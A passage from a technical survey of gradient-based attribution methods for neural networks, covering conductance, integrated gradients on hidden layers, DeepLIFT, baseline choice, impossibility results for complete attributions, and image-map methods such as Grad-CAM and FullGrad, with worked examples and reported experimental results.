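The definition of conductance uses the gradient of each hidden unit with respect to every input. To compute these gradients, Dhamdhere and colleagues had to add several gradient operators to their software, and the computation scaled so poorly that they limited one experiment to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) showed in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that conductance can be computed without these gradients.

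Their proof takes three steps. First, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the speed at which input i moves along the line, dxᵢ/dα. Second, the sum over inputs can move inside the integral, and ∂M/∂y can move out of the sum because it is the same for every input. Third, what remains in the sum is Σᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ · dxᵢ/dα, which by the chain rule is the speed of the unit itself, dy/dα. The result is

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂y · dy/dα dα

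This is integrated gradients on the hidden layer, along the path that the layer's activations follow as the input moves in a straight line. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes conductance in the same way. To compute it, one divides the line into n steps and adds up, for each step, the gradient at the end of the step times the change in activation during it:

Σₖ (∂M/∂y at point k) × (y at point k − y at point k−1)

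Shrikumar and colleagues call this sum neuron integrated gradients. One forward and one backward pass at each point are enough for every unit in the network. For the saturated example, 5 steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96, compared with the exact value of 1.

The original formula still has one advantage over the sum over steps, because only its terms show how much of a unit's score comes from each input. Dhamdhere and colleagues used these terms to map the pixels that mattered to a filter.

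### Average gradient times total change

For inputs, the sum can be simplified further to the average gradient along the path times the total change in the input. This gives integrated gradients exactly, because each input changes at a constant rate along the path. The simplification is generally not exact for hidden units, because their activations usually change at varying rates.

Suppose y = x² and z = min(y, 1/4), with x going from 0 to 1. The gradient of z with respect to y is 1 until x reaches 0.5, when y reaches 1/4, and 0 after that. The average gradient is 0.5 and y changes by 1 in total, so the product is 0.5. But z only rises from 0 to 0.25. Conductance gives the correct value because it pairs each gradient with the change in y at that point:

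∫ 2x dx from 0 to 0.5 = 0.25

The simplified product is twice as large because y changes slowly at first and quickly later. Only a quarter of its change happens in the first half of the line, before saturation.

### A straight line through the hidden layer

We can make the unit move at a constant speed by moving the layer's activations, rather than the inputs, in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual ones. Multiplying the average gradient by the total change then gives the correct attribution, which is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 in the last example. For a layer with only one unit, this method and conductance always agree, because completeness requires that unit's attribution to equal the whole change in the prediction. They can disagree when the layer has two or more units.

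In the 2019 version of their paper, Dhamdhere and colleagues argue for conductance using an example with two inputs and two hidden units. Let y₁ = x₁², y₂ = x₂ and M = √y₁ · y₂, so that M equals x₁ · x₂ for positive inputs. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), integrated gradients gives each input a score of 0.5. Since y₁ depends only on x₁, it should arguably receive the same score as x₁, and its conductance is 0.5. Integrating along a straight line through the hidden layer instead gives 1/3 to y₁ and 2/3 to y₂. (The paper prints 2/3 for y₁ because it drops a factor of one half from the derivative.) No straight-line method that ignores the layers below can avoid this kind of mismatch.

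The authors also show that, for functions on a bounded grid, any hidden-layer method satisfying completeness and two other axioms must be a path method or a weighted combination of path methods. They do not claim that these axioms uniquely determine the path used by conductance.

Conductance can assign half the credit to a unit that is inactive at the input being explained. Let y₁ = min(x, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 0.5 and then falls back to 0 as x goes from the baseline 0 to the input 1. Let y₂ = x and M = min(y₁ + y₂, 0.8). Both units rise equally until x = 0.4, where M reaches 0.8 and stops changing, so each unit has a conductance of 0.4. But y₁ is 0 at both the input and the baseline, so replacing its activation with the baseline value would change nothing. Integrating gradients along a straight line from the hidden layer's baseline activations to its actual ones gives 0 to y₁ and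 0.8 to y₂. Conductance gives y₁ credit because it describes how the output came about along the path from the baseline to the input.

The straight hidden path also requires only two sets of activations, which can come from a clean run and a corrupted run. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, a later method for scoring connections, uses related paths between clean and corrupted runs.

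### What the early experiments showed

Dhamdhere and colleagues included conductance in the filter-removal experiment described earlier. Its correlation with the measured drops in class score was 0.79, compared with 0.487 for internal influence and 0.92 for gradient times activation. They discount the 0.92 because the test itself resembles taking a gradient. Conductance would also be expected to have a lower correlation because the test removed filters completely, while conductance measures a filter's contribution relative to its activation at the baseline. Each correlation covers the ten filters that its score ranked highest, so the three scores were not tested on the same filters.

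The two path scores differed more when the researchers removed filters in order of score until the classifier's prediction changed. With conductance, this took 3.7 filters on average, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. With internal influence, removing the top ten filters changed the prediction for only 5 images. The researchers did not report this test for gradient times activation.

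The sign problem appeared in a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The average correlation with ablation over 100 inputs was 0.88 for conductance and −0.43 for internal influence. Dhamdhere and colleagues say that internal influence often reverses the sign because it doesn't multiply by the word vectors, which are mostly negative in this network. Gradient times activation again had the highest correlation, at 0.99. On this evidence, conductance predicts ablations clearly better than internal influence does, but a single gradient multiplied by the activation does at least as well as conductance.

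The 2019 version replaces the ablation experiment with a feature-selection test. The researchers chose four sets of five ImageNet labels, and for each set they used about 30 images per label to find the filters with the highest scores. They then trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone and tested it on about 20 other images per label. The table shows the classifier's accuracy over all four sets, in percent.

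| Score used to choose filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| Gradient × activation | 56.9 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Internal influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 |

Conductance was ahead throughout, although its lead over gradient times activation shrank from 12 points to about 3 as the number of filters grew. The pattern was similar for a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they require. With five filters, conductance reached 86.58% and gradient times activation 73.16%, but with twenty, all four scores were between 91% and 94%. The test measures whether a filter carries information about a class. A filter can carry that information even if the network makes little use of it, so the results are only indirect evidence about contributions.

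Leino and colleagues also evaluated their measure by zeroing neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG16, an image classifier. To measure each neuron's influence on a class score, they averaged the score's gradient over images of that class. They kept only some of the neurons with the most positive and most negative influence, and set the rest of the layer to zero. If the reduced network recognised more images of the class without becoming less precise, they called it an expert. The table gives the recall, the share of a class's images that the network labels correctly, for five randomly selected classes.

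| Class | Whole network | Expert chosen by influence | Expert chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Precision was 1.0 in every case, so the networks never gave one of these labels to an image from another class. The experts chosen by influence used less than a quarter of the layer's 4,096 neurons, and as few as 1% were enough to match the whole network. The researchers picked the number of neurons that gave the best recall, which raises the absolute figures, but they did the same for the experts chosen by activation. The experiment is good evidence that an average gradient over a class identifies neurons that matter to that class better than activation does. It does not compare influence with any score that multiplies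 gradient by activation.

### When averaging made no difference

Shrikumar and colleagues tested whether neurons' scores predict the size of a change in the output, which requires more than ranking the neurons correctly. On a classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST), they selected the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from their values for a black image, and set them all to those values at once. They then compared the actual change in the output score with the change predicted by the sum of the neurons' scores. The table shows the average size of the error in two layers and the total running time.

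| Method | Error, first layer | Error, second layer | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron integrated gradients, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 |
| Neuron integrated gradients, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 |
| One gradient × change in activation | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 |

Averaging gradients over a path was no more accurate than using one gradient and took many times longer, though the researchers note that better batching would reduce the running time. They warn against generalising from this comparison, because a single gradient is vulnerable to saturation and they had deliberately chosen an output that avoids it, the class score before the softmax. Averaging may also have made little difference because the path dims the image towards black. In a ReLU network without biases, dimming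 shrinks all activations in proportion and leaves the gradients unchanged, so averaging would have little to correct in a network with small biases.

### DeepLIFT as a faster substitute

DeepLIFT, an older method by some of the same researchers, satisfies completeness without a path. It runs the network on the input and on the baseline, then works backwards from the output like an ordinary backward pass. Its Rescale rule replaces the slope of each ReLU with the change in the neuron's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. In the saturated example, z changes by 1 and y by 2, so this ratio is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in y gives the correct score of 1. By default, DeepLIFT uses a second rule, RevealCancel, in the fully connected layers. RevealCancel handles some cases where both the Rescale rule and integrated gradients fail, and it accounts for the lower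 errors in the table.

The drawback is that two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with these two:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks agree for every input. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both output 1. With a baseline of zero, the sum inside the first network's outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 0.5 and the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. In the second network, the sum rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1 and the scores are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. The same problem arises at hidden layers, because the part of the network above a layer can also be implemented in more than one way. The lower error may well matter more than this inconsistency to someone who only wants to predict how interventions affect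 one particular network.

### The baseline and the inputs along the way

All of these scores except averages over real data depend on the choice of baseline. In the saturated example, y has a conductance of 1 if the baseline is x = 0, but 0 if it is x = 0.5, where z has already reached its maximum. Both values are correct, since each measures the change from a different baseline. A black pixel always receives a score of zero relative to a black image, even if the network relies on its being black.

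Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has an output score near zero and contains no signal. A near-zero score alone is not enough. An imperceptible change to an image of a microscope could bring its score for "elephant" to zero, but attributions computed with that image as the baseline would partly reflect the change. For text, they recommend setting all word vectors to zero. The resulting input does not correspond to any text, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero represents unimportance.

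The points between the baseline and the input are also a concern because they can be unrealistic. A half-dimmed photograph is unusual, and a word vector halfway to zero does not belong to any word. Sarpong and Commey list both sensitivity to the baseline and unrealistic inputs among the common failures of attribution methods, and they recommend that studies report the baseline and path as modelling choices. This matters for the fireboat image, because almost all of the change in the network's output happened below a fifth of normal brightness, and nearly all of the credit comes from that range. Path averaging avoids the flat region around the real image only by relying on the network's behaviour on very dark images, which the network may rarely have seen in training.

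Leino and colleagues raise this objection against integrated gradients. Their own measure can avoid it by averaging over real images. They also reject completeness as a requirement because they consider it appropriate for dividing up an output but not for measuring sensitivity. They point out that even for dividing up credit, cooperative game theory has one index of voting power that satisfies completeness and another that does not, and the appropriate choice depends on how independent the voters are. FullGrad, a later method for image maps, keeps completeness but divides the credit between the network's inputs and its biases.

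### A limit on what complete scores can reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limitation. They consider questions about what happens if one feature of an input changes by at most some distance δ, such as whether the output would rise or fall. Someone who knows only the attribution scores has to decide between two possible behaviours. The theorem concerns methods with two properties:

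- Complete: the scores add up to the output minus its value at the baseline (or its average, if there are several baselines).
- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of other features. For every such method and every decision rule based on its scores, the theorem says that

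specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the probability of accepting the first behaviour when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second when it is true. Each is the probability for the worst-case model that shows the relevant behaviour. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

A model with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare three functions:

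- f(x) = x, which rises near the input
- f(x) = min(2x, 1), which is flat near the input
- f(x) = min(3x, 2 − x), which falls near the input

All three functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Any complete method must therefore give the feature a score of 1 in each case, so we cannot infer from the score what a small change would do. The general proof uses the same idea, keeping the function fixed near the input and changing it elsewhere to produce any desired score.

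The theorem assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the range of changes in question and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain these bent functions. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second assumption, but linear models do not. The result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that the scores are useless for any particular trained network. It also does not apply to all attribution methods. The plain gradient is not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reliably detects whether a sufficiently small change matters. Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

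To test whether the problem occurs in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They then used attribution methods to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing. Gradients and two other local methods could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. To answer a well-defined question, the researchers recommend changing the feature and running the model repeatedly.

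Their theorem concerns input features, but it also applies to the straight path through a hidden layer if we treat the activations as the features and the layers above as the model. The path for conductance also depends on the layers below, so we hold those layers and both inputs fixed, which fixes the path. Conductance is then complete, and when the layers above compute a sum of separate functions of the units, each unit's score depends only on its own function. The proof only needs to vary the layers above, so the same construction should work. Those layers must be flexible enough, so the theorem does not apply directly before the class scores, where the rest of the network is just a weighted sum.

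It also does not apply to the most common question about hidden units, which is what happens if we replace an activation with its baseline value. The range of changes then includes the baseline, which violates the first assumption. Completeness guarantees the right answer to this question if the layer has only one unit, but not if it has more. For example, h₁ had a conductance of 2 but patching effects of −2 and −6.

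## Combining gradients over channels, positions and layers into image maps

The methods described so far score each neuron or head separately, which produces too many scores to read for an image classifier. For example, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has about 100,000 neurons, arranged in 512 channels, each a 14 × 14 grid of activations from one filter. The grids keep the layout of the image, so a neuron at the top left of a grid responds to the top left of the picture. Researchers can therefore combine the scores at each position and show the result as a heat map over the image. Some ways of combining the scores lose the information about which class the map is meant to explain.

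### Extracting and aggregating

*There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) divides these methods into two stages. The first extracts a contribution at each position of a layer from that position's activations x and gradients g, which both have one entry per channel. The second aggregates each contribution into a single number.

Rebuffi and colleagues derive the contributions of positions from how training changes a network's weights. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, so the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights is a sum with one term per position. Each term measures how much its position would change the weights in a training step. To get such terms at any point in a network, they imagine inserting a layer that leaves its input unchanged, such as one that multiplies every channel by 1, and ask how training would change that layer.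 Michel and colleagues did the same when they multiplied each attention head by a mask equal to 1.

The inserted layer and the aggregation determine the method. The last column of the table gives the score of a position with x = (4, 1) and g = (3, −1).

| Inserted layer | Contribution | Aggregation | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0 to each channel | g | Largest absolute value | Gradient map | 3 |
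| Multiplies each channel by 1 | 12 and −1 | Sum | Gradient × activation | 11 |
| Multiplies each channel by 1 | 12 and −1 | Length of the positive part | Selective NormGrad | 12 |
| Convolution that copies its input | All products of an entry of g and an entry of x | Root of the sum of squares | NormGrad | 13.0 |

Rebuffi and colleagues proposed NormGrad and its selective variant. NormGrad gives high scores to positions with a large influence in either direction, so its maps are less class-specific than those of the other methods.

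### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM doesn't quite fit this scheme, because it averages gradients over positions before multiplying them by anything. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed it from an older method, class activation mapping (CAM). CAM only works for networks that average each channel of the last convolutional layer over its Z positions and then compute the class score as a weighted sum of these averages:

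M = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ

Here Aᵏᵢⱼ is the activation of channel k at position (i, j). If we swap the two sums, M becomes a sum over positions, and each position contributes (1/Z) Σₖ wₖAᵏᵢⱼ, which is what CAM plots.

Most networks have no such weights, so Grad-CAM uses gradients in their place. The weight of a channel is its gradient averaged over positions:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂M/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The map is the positive part of the weighted sum of channels:

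map at (i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏᵢⱼ)

In a network that CAM can handle, the gradient is wₖ/Z at every position, so both methods produce the same pattern apart from the ReLU. (Selvaraju and colleagues write αₖ = wₖ, which omits the constant factor.)

For example, a layer might have two channels and a 2 × 2 grid, with gradients that average 2 over the first channel and −1 over the second.

| Position | Channel 1: activation, gradient | Channel 2: activation, gradient | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM | Gradient × activation |
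|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4, 3 | 1, −1 | 8 − 1 = 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Top right | 0, 1 | 3, −1 | 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Bottom left | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bottom right | 0, 2 | 2, −2 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 | −4 |

Grad-CAM highlights the left side of the image. The ReLU removes the right side, which counts against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because positions with negative values probably belong to other objects, and they found that maps without it located the correct object less well.

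The finished map is coarse. In VGG-16 it has 14 × 14 cells and is then enlarged to the size of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest region where the map exceeded 15% of its maximum, and compared the box with the object's true position. For the top predicted class, the error rate was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for the pixel gradients of Simonyan and colleagues and 57.2% for CAM, which needs a modified and retrained network. This test measures whether the map locates the object, so a faithful map would score badly if the network recognised boats by the water around them.

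### Why averaging fails in earlier layers

Suppose a channel in an early layer responds equally to a dog on the left of an image and a cat on the right, with an activation of 1 at both positions. The gradient of the "dog" score is +1 on the left and −1 on the right. The average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the channel zero weight. For the "cat" score the two gradients are swapped, and the average is still zero. Gradient times activation gives +1 on the left and −1 on the right for "dog", and the reverse for "cat", so it shows which position supports each class. If the gradients for "dog" were +1 and −0.5 instead, the average would be 0.25, and Grad-CAM would highlight the dog and the cat equally.

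The average does less harm in the last convolutional layer, where dogs and cats tend to activate different channels. The activations then show where each animal is, and one weight per channel is enough to separate them. Rebuffi and colleagues measured how well a layer's activations distinguish between classes and found that this generally increases with depth, which fits this explanation.

They also tested the maps with the Pointing Game, which counts a hit if the highest point of the map for a class lies on an object of that class or within 15 pixels of it. On ResNet-50, another image classifier, Grad-CAM scored highest at the last convolutional layer. At most layers it scored below the 69.6% achieved by always pointing at the centre of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues had already reported that Grad-CAM distinguishes classes much less well in shallower layers.

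One remedy is to skip the averaging. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position. With each method at its best layer, gradient times activation and Grad-CAM scored almost the same in the Pointing Game, with 90.2% and 90.3% on ResNet-50 and 86.4% and 86.6% on VGG-16. So averaging does little harm at the layer where people normally use Grad-CAM, but a lot elsewhere.

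Grad-CAM++ changes the average instead. Its channel weight is

wₖ = Σᵢⱼ cᵏᵢⱼ × ReLU(∂M/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ)

where cᵏᵢⱼ is a coefficient that the method computes for each activation. According to *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), it improved the localisation of multiple objects in one image. But the ReLU now comes before the sum, so negative gradients no longer count. In the example with the dog and the cat, if both coefficients are 0.5, the channel gets a weight of 0.5 for "dog" and 0.5 for "cat". The map is no longer blank, but it is the same for both classes.

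### FullGrad: counting the biases

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, take a different approach and start from an exact formula for the output. As noted earlier, the output of a ReLU network without biases scales with its input, so f(kx) = k·f(x) for any positive number k. Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k = 1 gives

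f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For the inputs of the four-neuron network, this gives 2 × (−3) + 1 × 9 = 3, the correct output.

In a network with biases, the output scales by k only if we multiply the biases by k as well. The same differentiation then gives one extra term for each bias:

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ

We can check this on f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), a small network that computes the saturated function min(x, 1). It has two biases, both equal to 1, one inside the ReLU and one outside.

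| x | f(x) | Input term | Inner bias term | Outer bias term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three terms add up to f(x) in every row. At x = 2, the input and the inner bias have no local effect, so the whole output is attributed to the outer bias. Srinivas and Fleuret see this as an advantage over integrated gradients, because it accounts for saturation without a baseline. But the input gets no credit at x = 2, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. To see what the input did, we have to compare that row with the first, where the inner bias still cancels the outer one.

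The formula scores a neuron by its gradient times its bias, not its activation, so a neuron without a bias scores zero. The biases must include the shifts from batch normalisation, which many image networks use to adjust activations by averages collected during training. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these shifts are often much larger than the ordinary biases. For a smooth activation function, the biases must also include the constant in the function's straight-line approximation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat methods that include biases as a separate class in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*.

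### Why no input map can do both jobs

Srinivas and Fleuret argue that scores for the input alone cannot have two properties that people expect of them. They state both for functions made of linear pieces, such as ReLU networks:

- Weak dependence: within one linear piece, the map is constant and depends only on the weights and bias of that piece.
- Completeness: we can recover the output from the map and the input. This asks for less than the usual definition, in which the scores have to add up to the output.

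The proof is a counting argument. A linear piece with D inputs has D weights and one bias, but a map has only D scores, so two different pieces must share the same map. Completeness would then require them to give the same output for every input in a small region, which is possible only if their weights and biases are equal. The counting step assumes that the map varies continuously with the weights and bias, because an artificial code could otherwise pack D + 1 numbers into D. A similar argument covers completeness relative to a baseline, with exceptions that include networks without biases and cases where the input and the baseline lie on the same piece.

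Their example shows what this means for integrated gradients. Let f be x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are:

| Input | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Slopes at the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 | 3 and 1 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 and 1 |

For (4, 4), the first quarter of the path has slopes of 1 and 3 and the rest has slopes of 3 and 1. The average slope for x₁ is therefore 2.5, and its score is 2.5 × 4 = 10. For (1.5, 1.5), the first piece takes up two thirds of the path, and x₂ comes out ahead. The output is three times as sensitive to x₁ at both points, so Srinivas and Fleuret call the second result counter-intuitive. (A ReLU network cannot compute this exact function, which jumps to 0, but it could compute a continuous one with the same slopes around the path.)

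The scores for (1.5, 1.5) still correctly describe how the output rose from 0 to 6 along the path. They mislead only if someone reads them as sensitivities, and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns the same mistake. FullGrad's exact decomposition avoids the conflict because it uses more numbers. Its gradients and bias terms are constant within a linear piece, and together with the input they give the exact output.

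### The decomposition and the plotted map

An image network can have bias terms at millions of positions, so Srinivas and Fleuret also define a single map for viewing. It is

ψ(input × gradient) + Σ ψ(bias terms of a channel)

where the sum runs over all channels of all convolutional layers. The function ψ takes absolute values, rescales them to between 0 and 1, and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

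Neither property fully holds after this step. If a channel has terms of +5 and −5 at two positions, they cancel in the output, but both appear in the map at full magnitude. Rescaling makes a channel whose largest term is 0.01 count as much as one whose largest term is 10. The map also leaves out the biases of fully connected layers. Srinivas and Fleuret state that the map is approximate and is subject to their impossibility result.

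Two experiments compared FullGrad's map with those of other methods. On ImageNet, blacking out the pixels each method scored lowest changed the network's output less for FullGrad than for Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and two other gradient methods. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images, removing the pixels each method scored highest from every image and retraining the classifier reduced its accuracy most for FullGrad. Both tests have known weaknesses. Black pixels create artificial edges, and in VGG-16, removing the pixels that several methods scored highest changed the output about as much as removing random ones, so the researchers removed the lowest-scoring pixels in the ImageNet test instead. In the CIFAR-100 test, the retrained network can learn from the shape of the removed areas.

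### Randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). As Srinivas and Fleuret describe them, replacing the network's weights with random numbers should change the map, and so should training the network on random labels. A map that stays the same cannot explain what the network learned.

The exact FullGrad decomposition does well by this standard. Its terms add up to the output, so any parameter change that alters the output must alter at least one term. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the input gradient lacks this property. In f(x) = w₁·ReLU(w₀x + b₀) + b₁, for example, changing b₁ changes the output but not the gradient. Whether this matters for an image map is debatable, because b₁ adds the same amount to the score of every image.

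FullGrad's plotted map did much worse when Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) tested it in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*. They replaced the weights of VGG-16 with random values, layer by layer from the last to the first, and compared the maps for 1,000 images before and after. The maps from FullGrad and guided backpropagation changed little. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at every ReLU, and Selvaraju and colleagues had combined it with Grad-CAM to add fine detail.

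Two other methods, gradient times activation and selective NormGrad, passed the same kind of test. Rebuffi and colleagues ran it on VGG-16 and found that both methods' maps looked random by the time the changes had reached the fourth of the network's five blocks, though they show this for only one image. Failing the test can rule out a method, but passing is weak evidence that its scores are right, because a map of random numbers generated from the weights would pass too.

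### What happens when the sign is lost

Khakzar and colleagues trace these failures to how the methods treat negative gradients. Grad-CAM++ discards them, while FullGrad makes negative terms positive. In both cases, evidence against a class can no longer cancel evidence for it, and the map shows whatever stands out in the image. Grad-CAM applies its ReLU only after summing the channels, so it keeps this cancellation.

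To test this, they compared each method's map for the most likely class with its map for the least likely class. A correlation near 0 between the two is best. They also played the Pointing Game on images with several kinds of object, first with a separate map for each class, then with the top class's map for all of them. If the accuracy hardly drops, the maps for different classes must highlight much the same place.

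| Method | Correlation between classes | Accuracy with separate maps (%) | Accuracy with one map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 74.1 | 48.9 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.37 | 66.2 | 54.1 |
| FullGrad | 0.48 | 58.4 | 50.5 |
| Grad-CAM with absolute values | 0.69 | 60.4 | 58.1 |

Comparing the first and last rows is the most informative, because the two methods differ only in that the last takes absolute values before summing. Taking absolute values raised the correlation from 0.03 to 0.69, and in earlier layers the correlation reached 0.94 to 0.99. The earlier layers also produced sharper maps, which people could easily mistake for more detailed explanations.

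The evidence against FullGrad is less direct, since Khakzar and colleagues did not test a version that keeps the signs. FullGrad's correlation of 0.48 is also close to the 0.44 they measured for plain input gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret had compared FullGrad with and without absolute values. A map without them did much better in a test that involved removing pixels to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3. But leaving them out gave worse results in their two main tests, which reward finding important regions regardless of sign. They therefore advise choosing the processing to suit the application. Keeping the signs is better for explaining why the network predicted one class rather than another.

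### Where FullGrad's gain comes from

FullGrad differs from Grad-CAM in two respects, since it includes biases and combines all layers. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, separated the two. She first showed that the exact formula holds at every layer, not only at the input:

f(x) = sum of gradient × activation over the layer + sum of bias terms in all later layers

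In the network for 1 − ReLU(1 − x), for example, the hidden neuron outputs 0.5 when x = 0.5. Its gradient is −1, so its term is −0.5, and adding the outer bias of 1 gives the correct output of 0.5. When a layer's gradient times activation scores do not add up to the output, the missing amount is therefore the sum of the bias terms in later layers. (Like the original, it requires all routes to the output to pass through the layer.)

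She then compared maps made from activations with maps made from biases. Her test removed the least important pixels until the classification changed and recorded how much of the image had been removed. As a control, she repeated it with maps from other images. In VGG-16, activations gave better maps than biases in every layer. Summing the activation maps of only the top three layers beat FullGrad, and summing those of all hidden layers was better still. Adding the input term made the results worse, although the exact decomposition requires it. Her version of FullGrad combined the biases by layer instead of by channel, so it wasn't exactly the original method.

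In a second experiment, she gradually reduced the biases of ResNet-50 to zero while retraining it. The network kept more than 99% of its performance, and gradient times activation now added up to the class score at every layer. The signed maps became more accurate, but the best unsigned maps did not improve. She concludes that FullGrad works well because it combines layers, and that completeness has little effect on map quality.

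The results of Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that combining layers helps only some methods. They compared the best single layer with the best of several weighted combinations in the Pointing Game. For gradient times activation, combining layers raised accuracy from 90.2% to 91.2% on ResNet-50 and from 86.4% to 86.9% on VGG-16. On images with small objects and several classes, the gains were 2 to 3 points. Selective NormGrad also improved in all four comparisons, but none of the other seven methods did. Grad-CAM fell from 86.6% to 80.6% on VGG-16, as expected if its early maps contain little information about the class. Grabska-Barwińska likewise found that the top two layers of ResNet-50 were enough and that adding more made the maps slightly worse.

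These studies use different tests, so it is hard to name a best method. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, finds the same problem among gradient-based methods in general and considers none of them universally superior.

### Vision transformers

Many image classifiers are now transformers, which cut the image into patches and treat each patch as a token. They have no convolutional channels, so using Grad-CAM on them requires a substitute. According to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), a common choice is to take the activations at a normalisation layer in the last block, treat the entries of each token's vector as channels, and arrange the tokens in a grid.

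The map depends heavily on the exact layer used. A standard vision transformer makes its prediction from an extra class token, which collects information from the patches through attention. After the last attention layer, the patch tokens no longer affect the output, so their gradients are zero and averaging them gives a blank map. Before that layer, the gradients are generally not zero, but every token already contains information from other parts of the image, so its score may not refer to its own patch.

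*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places in each layer to take activations from and two ways to weight them, by the gradients of the class token or by the average over patches. A 12-layer model such as ViT-B/16 therefore allows 6 × 2 × 12 = 144 maps, before counting the ways to combine attention heads. For one photograph of a terrier, some of these maps highlighted the dog, while others highlighted the background or looked almost inverted. Middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the last layer.

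They also read 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or similar methods to vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and only 26 justified the adaptation or explicitly built on an earlier one. The sample comes from a few large venues and may not represent the whole field. Even so, when readers are told only that a paper "used Grad-CAM" on a transformer, they often cannot tell which map it shows, and the researchers may have picked the one that looked most convincing.

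Other methods use the attention weights, which already link one token to another. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* mentions Grad-SAM, which multiplies attention maps by class gradients, and Gradient Attention Rollout, which also follows attention from layer to layer. Wall and colleagues show that in models that combine images with text, the attention from each word to the image patches can produce a separate map for that word.

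FullGrad's formula is also less useful in a transformer. Doubling LayerNorm's input leaves its output unchanged, so a score that depends on the residual stream only through LayerNorm does not scale with the stream. In the earlier example with the vector (3, 4), the output was 0.6 and the gradient was (0.128, −0.096). Gradient times activation sums to 0.384 − 0.384 = 0, so the formula assigns the entire output to an implicit bias. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2026), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, trace such discrepancies to the parts of the gradient that describe how attention weights and normalisation respond to a change, and propose a backward pass that omits those parts.

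## Scoring connections between components, and learned features

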